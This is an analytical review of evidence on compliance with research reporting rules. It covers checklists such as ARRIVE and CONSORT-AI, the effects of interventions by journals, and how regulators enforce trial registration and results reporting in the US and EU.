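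Across these fields, authors usually report what they did to the animals and what they measured. They are much less likely to report precautions against bias from their own expectations, such as randomisation and blinding. One possible explanation is that a paper still reads smoothly without saying how the animals were assigned, whereas it is hard to describe an experiment without mentioning the drug. Another is that the authors took no such precautions and preferred not to say so. An audit of reporting cannot distinguish between these explanations.

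### Trials of AI systems

CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, is an extension of CONSORT for trials that test an AI system on patients or clinicians. It adds 14 items, including which version of the algorithm the researchers used, how they handled poor-quality input, and whether others can obtain the system or its code.

In an early audit, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) scored 65 trials on all 51 checklist items, old and new. The median trial reported 90% of the items, but far fewer trials reported the details a reader would need to find the same system again. Only 20% gave the algorithm version, and 42% reported whether and how readers could access the system or code.

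Trials that reported using CONSORT-AI included a median of 96% of items, compared with 84% for trials that named no guideline. Again, this may be because careful authors are more likely to use a checklist. Only three of the 52 journals required or recommended CONSORT-AI, so the audit provides little evidence of what a journal requirement would achieve.

A newer audit covers generative AI, mostly chatbots built on large language models. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) scored 74 trial reports on the 14 AI items alone. Nearly all stated the system's intended use, but only 23% gave full details of its version. Of the 72 reports that should have described how the researchers handled poor-quality input, none did so fully.

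Ko and colleagues argue that some of these gaps come from the checklist itself. Its developers wrote the input items with medical images and similar data in mind. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for images before a trial begins, but a chatbot receives whatever a participant types. The checklist also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, although the prompt can change the model's answers considerably. Only 27% of the reports included it.

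The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64% of applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the difference remained statistically significant for only two items: access to the system, and how people handled its input. The reports that cited the guideline were not detectably better at reporting the system's version. With only nine such reports, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the result fits the argument that encouraging authors to use a checklist will not improve reporting of an item they find hard to apply.

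### How the measure changes the result

These audits define completeness differently, and the same set of papers can appear well or poorly reported depending on the definition. An auditor can calculate the average share of checklist items reported, count the papers that report every item, or look at one important item.

| Audit | Average completeness | Papers that report everything | One important item |
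|---|---|---|---|
| Martindale and colleagues, 65 AI trials | 90% of items (median) | 3% | Algorithm version: 20% |
| Ko and colleagues, 74 reports of generative AI trials | 49% of AI items | At most 3% | Full details of version: 23% |
| *Machine perfusion of the liver and in vivo animal models* | 49% of maximum score | None | Sample size calculation: under 30% |

Full compliance is hard to achieve when a checklist is long. If authors report each item with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that a paper covers all 51 items of CONSORT-AI is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.5%. For a ten-item list, it is about 35%. Two of Martindale's 65 trials (3%) reported every item, which is more than this calculation predicts, presumably because authors who are careful about one item tend to be careful about others. Low rates of full compliance may therefore reflect the length of the list as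 much as the authors' conduct.

An average treats all checklist items as equal, so a paper gains as much for identifying itself as a randomised trial in the title as for explaining how the researchers concealed the allocation. Turner and colleagues warn that total scores can mislead for this reason.

Auditors must also decide what counts as reporting a single item. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* gave a paper two points if it addressed every part of an item, one point if it addressed some parts, and none otherwise. Ko and colleagues accepted an item only if the report answered every question under it. By that rule, 12% of reports passed the item on how researchers obtained and selected the input data. When Ko and colleagues instead calculated the average share of questions answered, the figure for that item was 46%. The figure for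 the item on how people handled the input rose from 34% to 69%.

This partly explains why the two AI audits differ so much. On the 14 AI items, the median trial in the earlier audit scored 86%, while the reports in the later audit fully covered 49% of the applicable items. Martindale and colleagues also counted items that did not apply to a trial as reported, whereas Ko and colleagues excluded them. The audits covered different technologies too, so the lower figure is not evidence that reporting got worse between 2024 and 2026.

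The strict score on an item is the most useful measure for a reader who needs that particular fact. In the breast cancer studies, 68% of papers mentioned randomisation, but none described the method. The choice between lenient and strict scoring would also arise with a rule for model cards, because a card can have nearly every field filled in and still not identify the exact base model.

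## What improves reporting when journals step in?

Reporting improves very little when journals only ask authors for a checklist or only remind peer reviewers to look for missing items. Larger gains have come when someone assigned to check manuscripts told authors what to add. The evidence that requests and reminders do little is stronger than the evidence that checking works, because researchers tested requests and reminders in randomised trials with hundreds of papers, while the most encouraging trial of checking had 24 manuscripts.

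### Asking authors for a checklist

Journals can go beyond endorsing a guideline by asking authors for the completed form. Hair and colleagues tested this with ARRIVE at PLOS ONE. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the journal's usual handling or to an extra email requesting a checklist. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

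The journal's staff emailed authors that a manuscript could not go forward without a checklist, but after asking a second time they passed the manuscript on whether or not they had received one. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

PLOS ONE accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 762, apparently with two digits swapped.) Hair and colleagues divided ARRIVE into 38 subitems, and none of the 672 papers complied with all of them. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem.

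After correction for the number of comparisons, only one subitem improved significantly. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers described the animals' husbandry (living conditions such as lighting, temperature and food), compared with 52.1% in the control group. Reporting of husbandry may have improved because authors can easily add a missing detail such as the lighting, whereas they can't add a sample size calculation they never did. In the checklist group, 7.6% of papers reported a sample size calculation, compared with 3.5% in the control group, and 19.2% reported blinded assessment of the results, compared with 18.8%.

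The result for randomisation is less clear. In the control group, 29.1% of papers stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 41.5% in the checklist group. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide between groups of about 300, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons, and Hair and colleagues did not test it for significance. They also sized the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on one subitem. Asking for a checklist may therefore have small benefits that this trial could not confirm.

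Most authors evidently completed the checklist without adding much to the paper. Only 31 of the 332 papers in the checklist group lacked a checklist, and excluding them gave similar figures, so the poor result was not due to authors ignoring the request.

The request also raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine, including the time authors took to reply. A model hub that required uploaders to fill in a form but never read the answers would be taking much the same approach as PLOS ONE did here.

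### Requiring answers that editors follow up

In May 2013, the publisher of the Nature journals introduced a stricter policy, requiring authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising a manuscript, after the journal had already shown serious interest in the paper. Authors had to say whether they had randomised, used blinding or excluded any animals or samples from the analysis, and how they had chosen the sample size. Editors worked closely with authors to get the checklist completed.

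The NPQIP Collaborative group (2019), led from Edinburgh like the PLOS ONE trial, compared 443 papers from Nature journals, some submitted before the change in policy and some after, with 436 papers on similar topics from other publishers in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* Trained assessors scored the papers after a colleague had removed dates and authors' names. A paper passed on randomisation, blinding or sample size if its authors stated what they had done, even if they stated that they had not taken the precaution.

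For animal experiments, the shares of papers that passed were:

| Item | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Sample size | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |

Reporting of randomisation rose by 58 percentage points in the Nature journals and by 6 in the others, so general improvement over time can explain only a small part of the Nature journals' increase. Most studies of endorsement lacked this kind of comparison.

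Most papers still missed at least one of the four items after the change. None of 203 papers with animal experiments passed on all four before it, compared with 31 of 189 (16%) afterwards. The NPQIP group had originally set a target of 80%, which would require authors to address each item about 95% of the time if the four were independent. Papers did worst on reporting exclusions. The checklist also asked for the animals' sex, but only 52% of the later papers gave it.

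Many authors passed by admitting that they had not taken a precaution. Of the 115 later papers that passed on blinding, 73 stated that nobody had been blinded. Of the 117 that passed on sample size, 90 stated that the authors had not calculated it. This suggests that editors can get authors to disclose missing precautions they would otherwise not have mentioned.

The study was not randomised, and the new policy probably came with more attention to reporting from editors and peer reviewers. The NPQIP group could not separate the effect of the form from that of the added attention. The other journals were also not a close match, because the group chose papers by topic and date. Those papers came from 198 journals, few of which had comparable staff or prestige. The journal *Stroke* provides some support from outside the Nature group. It began to require similar details after 2009, and its animal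 papers reached similar levels of reporting, well above those in its publisher's other journals.

The group did not see the authors' completed checklists either. Editors may have let incomplete checklists through, or they may have accepted answers that the assessors later rejected. A completed checklist is also a poor guide to what the paper reports. The NPQIP group cites a small comparison of CONSORT checklists with published trials, which found that they agreed in only one case out of six.

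Of the PLOS ONE papers whose authors received a checklist request, 0.9% addressed all four items, compared with 16% in the Nature journals. Editorial follow-up is a plausible reason for the gap. But the Nature checklist was also much shorter than ARRIVE, and authors received it when they were close to acceptance and risked losing a paper in a prestigious journal.

### Reminding peer reviewers

Peer reviewers already read the manuscript closely, so asking them to look for missing items takes a journal almost no effort. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned randomised trial of such a request. Reviewers in one group would receive an extra email listing ten CONSORT items that are important and often badly reported, including the primary outcome, allocation concealment, harms and funding. The email would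 briefly explain each item and ask reviewers to request anything missing. The researchers hoped to raise the average share of these items that papers reported adequately from 56% to 70%.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) gives the results of that trial and a companion trial. The first took place at seven journals, including The BMJ and PLOS ONE, and produced 243 published reports. The reports included 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the reminder and 66.6% when they had not. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 8.0, which excludes the 14-point gain the planners had hoped for.

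The companion trial covered 178 trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial begins, published in BMJ Open. Reviewers in the reminder group received ten items from SPIRIT, the counterpart of CONSORT for protocols. The protocols adequately reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it, a difference of 0.5 percentage points (−5.2 to 6.3). Both groups of protocols adequately reported fewer than half the items, which left plenty of room for improvement.

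Speich and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Peer reviewers are unpaid and busy, and they may know the reporting guidelines no better than authors do. For technical reasons, reviewers received the reminder and the journal's main instructions in separate emails, so some may have missed the reminder. Others may have asked for the missing details without getting them. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, because they cover the final papers and not what the reviewers wrote.

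Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007) describes how they added a statistician as an extra reviewer and suggested that the clinical reviewers use a checklist such as CONSORT, testing these changes to ordinary peer review separately and together. The improvement in reporting came from adding the statistician.

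A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (2016), pooled two trials from *Medicina Clínica* in which reviewers used a reporting checklist. Across 152 manuscripts, the final versions were better by 0.19 standard deviations (interval −0.22 to 0.61). This result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly substantial one.

### Giving one person the task of checking

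The most direct test of checking comes from BMJ Open. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly assigned 24 trial reports to ordinary peer review or to peer review plus a check for completeness by David Blanco, a PhD student with a background in statistics who had studied reporting guidelines for two years.

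Blanco focused on eight CONSORT items that matter for judging bias, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence, who was blinded and how many participants dropped out. He used the authors' checklist to find each item in the manuscript, then wrote a list of specific requests, with an example of good reporting for each. If the authors only called their trial "double-blind", for instance, he asked them to say who was blinded. The editor sent these requests to the authors in the decision letter, along with the ordinary reviews.

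The trial included only manuscripts submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist, so it shows what checking adds when a journal already asks for one. Even with the checklist, the 24 manuscripts adequately reported an average of only about 4.6 of the eight items before peer review.

After revision, the checked manuscripts averaged 7.01 of the eight items and the others 5.68. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Two senior researchers scored the manuscripts without knowing which ones Blanco had checked. Of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised, six reached all eight items and two more improved. Of the nine unchecked ones, three improved slightly, mostly because an ordinary reviewer asked for a missing detail.

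Editors rejected six manuscripts after review, three from each group, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues assigned each one a score of eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of success for the journal. This rule is odd, because a manuscript that had reported two items is scored as if it had reported six. But the result does not depend on the rule, since the difference between the groups was 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75) in the 18 revised manuscripts alone.

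The effect disappears only under the least favorable assumption, that the rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved at all and those in the other group would all have reached eight. The difference is then 0.03. Blanco and colleagues call this highly unlikely, and they are surely right, but the trial was so small that three manuscripts per group could erase the result. It also relied on one journal and one checker, who had helped design the trial.

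The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, which works out to about an hour for each additional item reported. Well-reported manuscripts took as long to check as poorly reported ones. The checking did not lead to more rejections, and every author who was asked for a revision returned it on time.

### Could less experienced people do it?

Junior researchers with good instructions might be cheaper checkers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 people, most of them physicians, who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each completed online training, then checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks CONSORT items into simple yes-or-no questions. The tool covers eight areas of CONSORT and also asks whether the authors changed the trial's main outcome after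 registering the trial. The researchers asked participants to spend at most 30 minutes on the manuscript but did not time them.

Chauvin and colleagues compared these assessments and the original peer reviewers' comments with the judgement of two experienced systematic reviewers. Across the eight CONSORT areas, the junior researchers detected 86% of the reporting gaps and the original reviewers detected 20%. The comparison favours the junior researchers, who had only this task, while the original reviewers had a whole paper to assess. Even so, ordinary peer review missed most of the gaps, although manuscripts had an average of 2.5 reviewers each and all the journals endorsed CONSORT.

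The junior researchers also raised many false alarms. They flagged 593 problems across all nine areas, and the experienced reviewers disagreed with 241 of them (41%). The worst area was harms, where the junior researchers objected to 44 of the 48 manuscripts that the experienced reviewers considered adequate. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. Under COBPeer, an area is incomplete if a single detail is missing, while the experienced reviewers objected only to gaps that would obstruct a systematic review.

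The study's main result was the number of areas classified correctly out of nine, which was 6.39 for the junior researchers and 5.03 for the original reviewers. This measure makes both groups hard to judge because most areas were adequately reported. Someone who never flagged anything would have classified 5.5 correctly, more than the original reviewers did. The share of gaps found and the number of false alarms are more informative.

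Chauvin and colleagues did not randomise anything or send the comments to authors, so nobody knows whether the comments would have improved the published papers. They call for a randomised trial of a two-stage system in which junior researchers check the reporting before senior reviewers assess the science. The false alarms would matter more in such a system, because authors would have to answer them.

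### What editors consider feasible

In *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions*, Blanco, Hren and colleagues (2019) asked editors to rate the effectiveness and ease of nine ways to improve reporting. They invited 99 editors whom they expected to know the subject, and 24 replied. The respondents were therefore a small, interested group, and editors in general may be less willing to act.

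These editors rated a check by a trained editor or assistant as the most effective option, but also among the hardest to introduce. They thought the easiest option was asking authors for a checklist with page numbers, which had almost no effect at PLOS ONE. Their journals favored easier measures over more effective ones. Of the 19 journals represented, 11 required a completed checklist, but only one had a trained editor assess the reporting before the first decision.

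Most of the editors opposed giving the task to peer reviewers. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on whether a study is new, relevant and important, and they worried that extra duties would make willing reviewers even harder to find. They objected to using staff mainly because of the expense and delay. Some also pointed out that completeness is partly a matter of judgement, so an assistant would have to refer doubtful cases to someone else.

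Checking takes considerable staff time at a large journal. PLOS ONE published about 5,000 papers with animal research a year at the time of the ARRIVE trial. If each took 87 minutes to check, the work would occupy four or five people full time, and checking manuscripts that were later rejected would add to that. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the 87 minutes come from checking eight items in human trials.

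The editors suggested checking only the manuscripts that go out for peer review, and only a few core items in each. Authors' checklists would still be useful as an index to the manuscript, which is how Blanco used them at BMJ Open. Some editors also proposed rewarding authors who comply, for example with a discount on publication fees. The journal *Trials* already employs expert checkers, according to Speich and colleagues, so at least one publisher accepts the expense.

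Language models could reduce the cost, but a journal would need to know how far to trust them. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had three models assess the same 20 trials, and the assessments varied. Newer models have since replaced those three.

### Is it the checking that makes the difference?

The BMJ Open trial is the best evidence that checking authors' checklists improves reporting more than only asking for them. Both groups of authors had supplied a checklist, but somebody compared it with the manuscript for only one group. The Nature and *Stroke* results also support this, as does an observational study of a dental journal whose editors actively enforced CONSORT. None of these studies is strong evidence on its own, because the trial was tiny and the others weren't randomised.

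Researchers also disagree about an older randomised trial in which a statistician reviewed manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues count it, together with the BMJ Open trial, as showing a strong improvement. Blanco and colleagues describe its effect as only slightly positive and smaller than the investigators had hoped. The trial is probably also one of the two *Medicina Clínica* trials in the inconclusive meta-analysis. An expert check probably helps, but nobody has measured well how much.

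The reminder trials make it less clear that checking is what matters, because journals asked those reviewers to check too. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers with other priorities, and nobody made sure they did it. At BMJ Open, one person had the time and expertise to check. He also told authors exactly which details were missing, in a letter from an editor who could still reject the paper. The trial tested all of this together, so it cannot show whether the precise request or the editor's authority would be enough on its own.

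A larger trial with several checkers at more than one journal could show whether the gain at BMJ Open is typical.

| What the journal or researchers did | Design | Effect | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked authors for a checklist (Hair and colleagues) | Randomised, 672 accepted papers | Median of 39.5% of subitems reported, against 36.8%; one of 38 subitems clearly improved | One or two emails; about three more days in the editorial office |
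| Required a checklist at revision, with editors involved (NPQIP Collaborative group) | Before and after, with papers from other journals; not randomised | Animal papers addressing all four key items rose from 0% to 16%; other journals stayed at about 1% | Substantial editorial work, not measured |
| Reminded peer reviewers of ten items (Speich and colleagues) | Two randomised trials, 243 trial reports and 178 protocols | Gains of 2.7 and 0.5 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero | One email per reviewer |
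| Had a trained person check eight items (Blanco and colleagues) | Randomised, 24 manuscripts | 1.43 more items out of eight (0.31 to 2.58) | 87 minutes per manuscript |
| Had junior researchers check with an online tool (Chauvin and colleagues) | Comparison of accuracy on 119 manuscripts; not randomised | Found 86% of gaps in CONSORT items, against 20% for ordinary review; effect on papers unknown | Online training, then a requested maximum of 30 minutes |

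## What do funders and regulators achieve with conditions and penalties?

Researchers usually comply with a reporting rule if they must do so before getting something they want, such as publication or permission to run a trial. They comply much less with legal reporting duties that fall due after a trial ends, and regulators hardly ever punish them for failing to comply. British universities posted most of their missing trial results after 2019 because of public pressure, but a public ranking alone was probably not enough to make them do so.

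### Registration as a condition of publication

Trial registration makes it harder for researchers to hide trials that turn out badly. Before enrolling anyone, they enter the trial in a public database, stating which treatments they will compare, how many people they plan to recruit and which main outcome they will measure. Anyone can then see if the results never appear, or if the published paper reports a different main outcome.

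In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group that represents several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, an acceptable registry had to have a non-profit owner, give everyone free online access and include a minimum set of facts about each trial. At the time only ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government site, met these conditions. If a trial began enrolling on or after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register it before the first patient joined, while they had until 13 September to register trials already under way.

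Companies and researchers at first resisted registering clinical trials because they feared it would be a burden and stifle competition, but the later response was "overwhelming", according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008). *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that registrations at a Japanese registry peaked around the September deadline, and it cites a similar peak at ClinicalTrials.gov. After the deadline, new registrations in Japan fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years.

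Much of the peak was therefore probably a backlog of trials already under way. The journals allowed these late registrations, which protect readers less because a researcher who registers halfway through a trial may have seen some of the data and can choose a main outcome to fit it.

Authors followed the rule much more often in the journals that made it than in other journals that adopted it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined 302 trial reports from November 2010. In the ICMJE's own journals, 38 of 39 reports (97%) gave a registration number. In other journals that say they follow the committee's requirements, 95 of 190 did (50%), only slightly more than the 33 of 73 (45%) in journals that do not follow them.

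Part of the gap may have other causes. Leading journals attract large trials whose sponsors would probably register anyway, and some authors register but forget to include the registration number in the paper. A search of the registries found 14 more registered trials among the 229 in journals that follow the ICMJE, which raises the registered share from 58% to 64%.

Late registration also continued roughly a decade after the journals' deadline. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. An editor who checks only for a registration number will miss late registration, but could detect it by comparing two dates in the registry.

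Rules against vague entries are harder to enforce. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* reports that the ICMJE said in 2005 that its journals would treat a registration as inadequate if it had "missing fields or fields that contain uninformative terminology". To apply that rule, an editor has to read the entry and decide whether an outcome such as "improvement in symptoms" is specific enough, which takes more time and judgement than checking for a registration number.

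### The American law on trial results

Registering a trial makes its existence public but not its results, so in 2007 the US Congress required sponsors to post results as well. The law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and that have some connection to the United States. It exempts Phase 1 trials, which are usually small early safety tests, and feasibility studies of devices. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, many other studies in the registry are also exempt, including observational studies and trials of behavioural treatments.

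The sponsor, the organisation that started the trial and controls it, is normally responsible for submitting a summary of the results to ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the last participant's final visit for the main outcome. Sponsors can get extra time, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). At that rate, a sponsor a year late could owe about $5.5 million for one trial.

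For the law's first decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered. A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 settled this with criteria that outsiders can check against the registry's data. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) applied the criteria to every trial in the registry. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had submitted them on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and late for another 964, which left 1,523 trials (36.2%) with no results.

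The deadline did seem to affect behaviour. Submissions rose steeply as the one-year mark approached, and the median time to submission was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. But the share of trials that met the deadline stopped improving in July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the organisations with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest.

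More sponsors may have complied since then. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the registry, compared with the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019. The FDA selected its studies differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The announcement also included no figure for results submitted on time.

### Warnings without fines

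The FDA usually starts with a warning letter called a pre-notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can fine the sponsor if it still hasn't complied 30 days later. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. On a single day in March 2026, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the registry's quality review.

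In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed eight recipients and no fines. Six of the eight entries include a response letter dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice, so a formal notice may at least get a sponsor's attention. The FDA sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

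DeVito and colleagues found no record of any fine up to 2020, though they estimated that strict enforcement could already have raised more than $4 billion. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (2026) reports no fines in the past five years.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. The agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM has also contacted 39 sponsors with poor records. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports an average rise in compliance of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors got worse. The analysis had no comparison group, and a change that small could easily have happened anyway.

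It is unclear how much fines would help, partly because people disagree about why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion over who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist.

The 2019 figures give some support to the lawyers' explanation, though companies would naturally prefer it. Large sponsors, which are more likely to have staff for this work, complied more often than small ones. Government bodies had the worst record, even though they have no share price to protect. Whatever had caused the delay, a real risk of fines would give any organisation a reason to put somebody in charge of the task, but it would have no effect on a company that has closed.

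DeVito and colleagues argue that compliance will improve only when regulators fine sponsors routinely. They may be right, but there is no American evidence to confirm it because the FDA has never routinely fined sponsors.

### Public rankings and political pressure in Europe

The European Union introduced a similar duty for nearly all medicine trials on its own register, with a final deadline of December 2016 for overdue results. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that, in January 2018, sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials that were due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%.

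Sponsors had marked another 3,392 trials as finished without giving a completion date, so nobody could tell whether the results were overdue. Omitting the date could therefore keep a trial out of the compliance figures. Only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials in this group had results.

Goldacre and colleagues also launched a website that ranks sponsors and lists their missing trials. A few months later, in January 2019, a committee of the British parliament wrote to more than fifty universities and other public bodies that sponsor trials, telling them to post their missing results by the summer. It warned that it would then hold a public hearing and invite those with persistently poor records to explain themselves.

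*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) followed 20 major universities. The average university had posted 29% of its due results in October 2018 and 91% in June 2021. The 29% exaggerates the starting problem, because it gives a university with one due trial as much weight as a university with 61. With all due trials pooled, the share still rose from 51% (119 of 232) to 93% (737 of 796). The number of due trials more than tripled, perhaps partly because universities also corrected entries that had wrongly shown old trials as ongoing.

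A comparison with European research institutions suggests that the British parliamentary committee's letter mattered. Keestra and colleagues cite an assessment of 26 major European institutions that put their average at 28%. EU reporting rules and the public ranking applied to European sponsors generally, but the committee had written only to British institutions.

The other comparison comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, where British universities also register trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of their trials on the registry that were due to have summary results still had none. The committee had not asked about those trials, and the American law covered only four of them. The universities seem to have done what the committee asked and little more.

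The public ranking probably still helped, because anyone could use it to look up a university's missing trials. A similar ranking seems to have achieved less in the United States, where it lacked political backing. The same researchers set up the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors covered by the American law, and were still updating it in November 2026. They had published their method by February 2018, but on-time reporting levelled off that July.

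German university hospitals also reported many more results on the EU register than they did elsewhere. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* attributes this to the combined effect of the legal duty, the public ranking, follow-up work by academics and media coverage. Because all four were present at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

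### Europe's new register

A new EU law took effect in 2022, with a new register called CTIS. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials with results due. Bruckner founded the campaign group TranspariMED and was one of Keestra's co-authors. His team found that sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20. The other 98 had no substantive results.

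Some sponsors had uploaded nearly useless documents. The team found 47 documents uploaded as results that omitted the number of participants, the data for at least one main outcome, or both. In some cases readers could not tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. Bruckner concludes that regulators never looked inside the files. More required information may be missing, because his team checked only two of the 24 items the law requires, according to Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight*.

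Sponsors of the same trials were far more careful with registration data than with results. STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results* reports that more than 99% of the expected registration data were present, while only 42% of the trials had complete results. Sponsors use this system to apply for permission to run a trial, so they have to enter the registration data before they can start. Results are due after the trial ends, when the sponsor needs nothing further from the regulator.

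This is probably the best evidence in this section that preconditions work, because the comparison involves the same sponsors, trials and database. It is still imperfect, because describing a planned trial is less work than analysing a finished one, and a sponsor with disappointing results may have a reason to delay reporting them.

The power to punish sponsors who do not report belongs to national regulators. An earlier survey described in RAPS's *Euro Roundup* found seven countries with a legal framework for this, three of which had not yet set a penalty. Most of the others had maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000, and Belgium's maximum was €250,000. Citeline found no sanctions for missing results on CTIS as of August 2026.

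Responsibility is also divided. Member states supervise trials, the European Commission makes sure the law is properly implemented, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the database, according to EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). The agency has added email reminders and a way for national regulators to see which trials are overdue. It plans to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026.

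TranspariMED welcomes these steps in *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* but identifies two gaps: the public still cannot easily see which sponsors are overdue, and nobody is responsible for checking what sponsors upload. In the United States, reviewers do check results before the registry accepts them, often more than once per trial. This costs up to $14.5 million a year.

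### What funders can require

Funders are in a strong position to set conditions because researchers need the money before they can start. Funders can also withhold a final payment until the results appear, or refuse further grants to people who have not reported earlier work.

Early results from a Japanese funding rule were disappointing. From April 2007, researchers had to register trials in a Japanese registry before applying for grants from the country's health ministry. But registrations at the registry described earlier stayed below 40 a month until at least May 2008. They began to rise slowly that June, and rose quickly only from April 2009.

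That doesn't prove the condition failed. Applicants could use other Japanese registries, and one grant programme may fund too few trials to affect a national count much. A better measure would be the change after April 2007 in the share of grant-funded trials that researchers registered in advance.

In the United States, the government's medical research funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), can withhold grant money when results are overdue. Despite this threat, reporting at universities is still far from complete. At the seven California universities, 46% of trials had summary results in a registry, although the law did not cover all of these trials and NIH may not have funded them all.

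Several British funders ask for more than registration. The Medical Research Council, Wellcome and the NC3Rs (which produced ARRIVE) all expect the animal researchers they fund to follow the guideline. This condition is harder to enforce than registration because somebody has to read the paper to check compliance, and the paper often appears after the funder has paid out the grant. To measure the effect, researchers could compare papers from these grants with papers on similar topics by people who had no such condition, as the NPQIP group did for Nature's checklist policy.

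### Which features explain the results?

The cases differ in whether compliance is a yes-or-no fact, whether outsiders can see a breach, whether authors must comply to get something they want, and whether anyone penalizes breaches.

| Rule | Yes-or-no fact? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does something the author wants depend on it? | Penalties used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration for ICMJE journals, from 2005 | Yes, apart from vague entries | Yes | Yes, publication | Journals can refuse the paper | 97% of reports gave a registration number in 2010 |
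| Registration for Japanese health ministry grants, from 2007 | Yes | Partly, since applications are not public | Yes, a grant | Unclear | No visible rise at one registry for over a year |
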